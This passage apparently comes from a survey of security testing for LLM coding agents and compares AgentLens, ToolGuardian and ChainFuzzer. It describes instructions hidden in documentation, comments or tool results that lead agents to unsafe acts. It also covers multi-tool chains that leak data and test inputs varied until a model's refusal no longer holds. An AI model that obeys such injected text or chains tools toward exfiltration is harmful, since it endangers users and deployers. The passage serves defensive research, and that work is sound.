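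A visible guard may not work, and a weakness may be in code that the agent never reaches. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by combining static analysis with test runs. The AgentLens analyser builds a graph of the agent's components and adds known weaknesses from public vulnerability reports and from a model's review of the code. It also records the agent's guardrails, such as permission checks and requests for approval, as constraints on each path.

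AgentLens then looks for paths from an outside input to a sensitive operation. For each path, it prepares a realistic conversation of up to five turns and runs the agent with its guardrails on. It reports a vulnerability only if the run produces a security violation, and security experts review the findings.

The team tested AgentLens on five widely used coding agents. It produced 70 candidate paths and confirmed vulnerabilities on 44 of them (63%). Audits took about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the findings have public CVE entries. One concerns Aider, a coding assistant that fetches web addresses without checking whether they lead to an internal network. Aider asks the user to confirm each fetch, and an analyser that records only that a confirmation exists could wrongly classify it as protection.

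About half of the published cases are less clearly architectural, because the outcome depends partly on the model. In these cases, instructions in a project's documentation, comments or tool results lead the model to do something unsafe. By contrast, a flaw in the coding agent Roo-Code let a patch change files outside the project folder, which a programmer can prevent with a check in the code.

Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so nobody can calculate how many AgentLens missed. Lv and colleagues therefore also tested it on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found none in one run and two in each of two others. Its training data may have included public reports of these vulnerabilities, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memorisation does not explain AgentLens's success.

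The same study also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, a testing tool that looks for flaws a single prompt can trigger. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz 3 and Agent Audit none. In Aider, AgentLens confirmed 8, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit 3. Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which it reported as exposed credentials. It had found 40 of 42 flaws in a benchmark, but that evidently does not guarantee useful results on a large real program.

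The 26 paths that AgentLens could not confirm may still be unsafe. A flaw might appear only after more than five turns, with a different test input or with another model. A single run can also miss vulnerabilities, since five repeated runs on Aider with the same graph each confirmed seven or eight.

### Vetting tools before an agent may use them

A developer can also check a third-party tool before adding it to an agent. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that collects four kinds of evidence, each of which takes more resources to collect than the last. The system reads the tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, runs it against simulated services and analyses its source code. It then applies written rules to reject the tool, restrict it, admit it with a warning or admit it freely.

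They tested ToolGuardian on eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real tools. The variants kept the original descriptions and functions.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Benign tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus operating system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus simulated runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
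| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The rules performed best when they used all the available information except source code, with an F1 of 0.86 for rejecting malicious tools. Adding source code analysis exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two benign ones. One of these controls a computer's terminal, so it legitimately needs capabilities that would be alarming in a weather tool. The rules never admitted a benign tool without restrictions, a drawback that the F1 score doesn't measure. With only 16 tools, changing one decision would noticeably alter the results.

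A simulated run misses behaviour that the test does not trigger. Source analysis can find the code behind that behaviour, but it may also flag code that never runs, and it is impossible if the supplier keeps the source private.

Vetting tools separately also misses dangerous combinations. In Ravindran and Deochake's example, a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects are each acceptable alone, but together they could send database records to an outside service. ToolGuardian blocks that combination only at run time. It classified all 20 run-time scenarios correctly, but the researchers had designed the scenarios and the rules together.

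### Testing by running the agent

ChainFuzzer, described by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, puts more of its effort into running the agent. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which ones cause a failure. ChainFuzzer works in three steps:

1. It searches the tools' code for dangerous operations that a tool's input can influence, then works backwards to find other tools that could supply that input.
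2. It generates a request that should make the agent call those tools in the right order. If the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer uses the record of the run to revise the request.
3. Once the agent follows the chain reliably, ChainFuzzer adds test data and checks whether the dangerous effect actually occurs.

Wu and colleagues applied ChainFuzzer to 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. It found 2,388 candidate chains and produced reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It reproduced 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (83%) required several tools. When the researchers switched off the search for chains, only 63 remained. This is strong evidence that testing tools one at a time misses most flaws of this kind.

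The middle step matters because models do not reliably follow a planned sequence. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the original requests and 95% with the revised ones. A developer who saw the model refuse unmodified test data might also wrongly conclude that the chain could not be exploited. Unmodified data triggered the dangerous effect in 18% of trials, but varied versions did so in 89%. These tests used GPT-4o, so the rates may differ for newer models.

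In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful data came from the user. The severity of these cases depends on how the developer deploys the agent. Someone who uses a personal agent to run a command on their own computer gains nothing, but a stranger who does the same through a company's online agent may have broken into its server. The other 140 cases involved outside data, such as web pages.

Running an agent to test it gives better evidence for each reported flaw than static analysis does, because the effect has occurred. But it can miss a flaw when the test fails. ChainFuzzer never obtained reliable requests for 175 candidate chains, and an effect may not appear if the test network blocks it or a credential is missing. ChainFuzzer's static search was also imperfect, as 183 of the 200 chains checked by hand were entirely correct. A complete test took an average of 3.4 hours and about six million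 tokens per application.

ChainFuzzer would probably also miss the leaked token. It looks for dangerous operations that a tool's input can influence, and the preferences tool takes no input. That tool always sends the shared state to a fixed server, so a tester has no harmful value to supply. ACaM finds the leak because it checks where secrets can go, regardless of what triggers the tool.

### Remote tools and later changes

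All these methods depend on what the developer can examine. In the two-agent program that Wang and colleagues describe, the email tool runs on another company's server. The program contains only the tool's label, its address and a setting that requires approval. An analyser can show that the agent may send data to this tool, but not what the tool does with the data. ToolGuardian could still examine the tool's description and the results of test calls, but a tool that behaves well during testing might behave differently later.

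Changes to local code are easier to handle because the developer can repeat the analysis. Agent Audit checked about 22,000 lines in under a second, so a team could run it on every change. ACaM is slower but still practical to run before each release and whenever a developer adds a tool.

Agent Audit can also connect to a running MCP server and inspect its tool descriptions without calling the tools, and it has a rule for detecting changes from a saved baseline. The rule would detect a new tool or a reworded description, but not a change to the server's code alone. Analysing the developer's own files again after such a change would give the same result as before.
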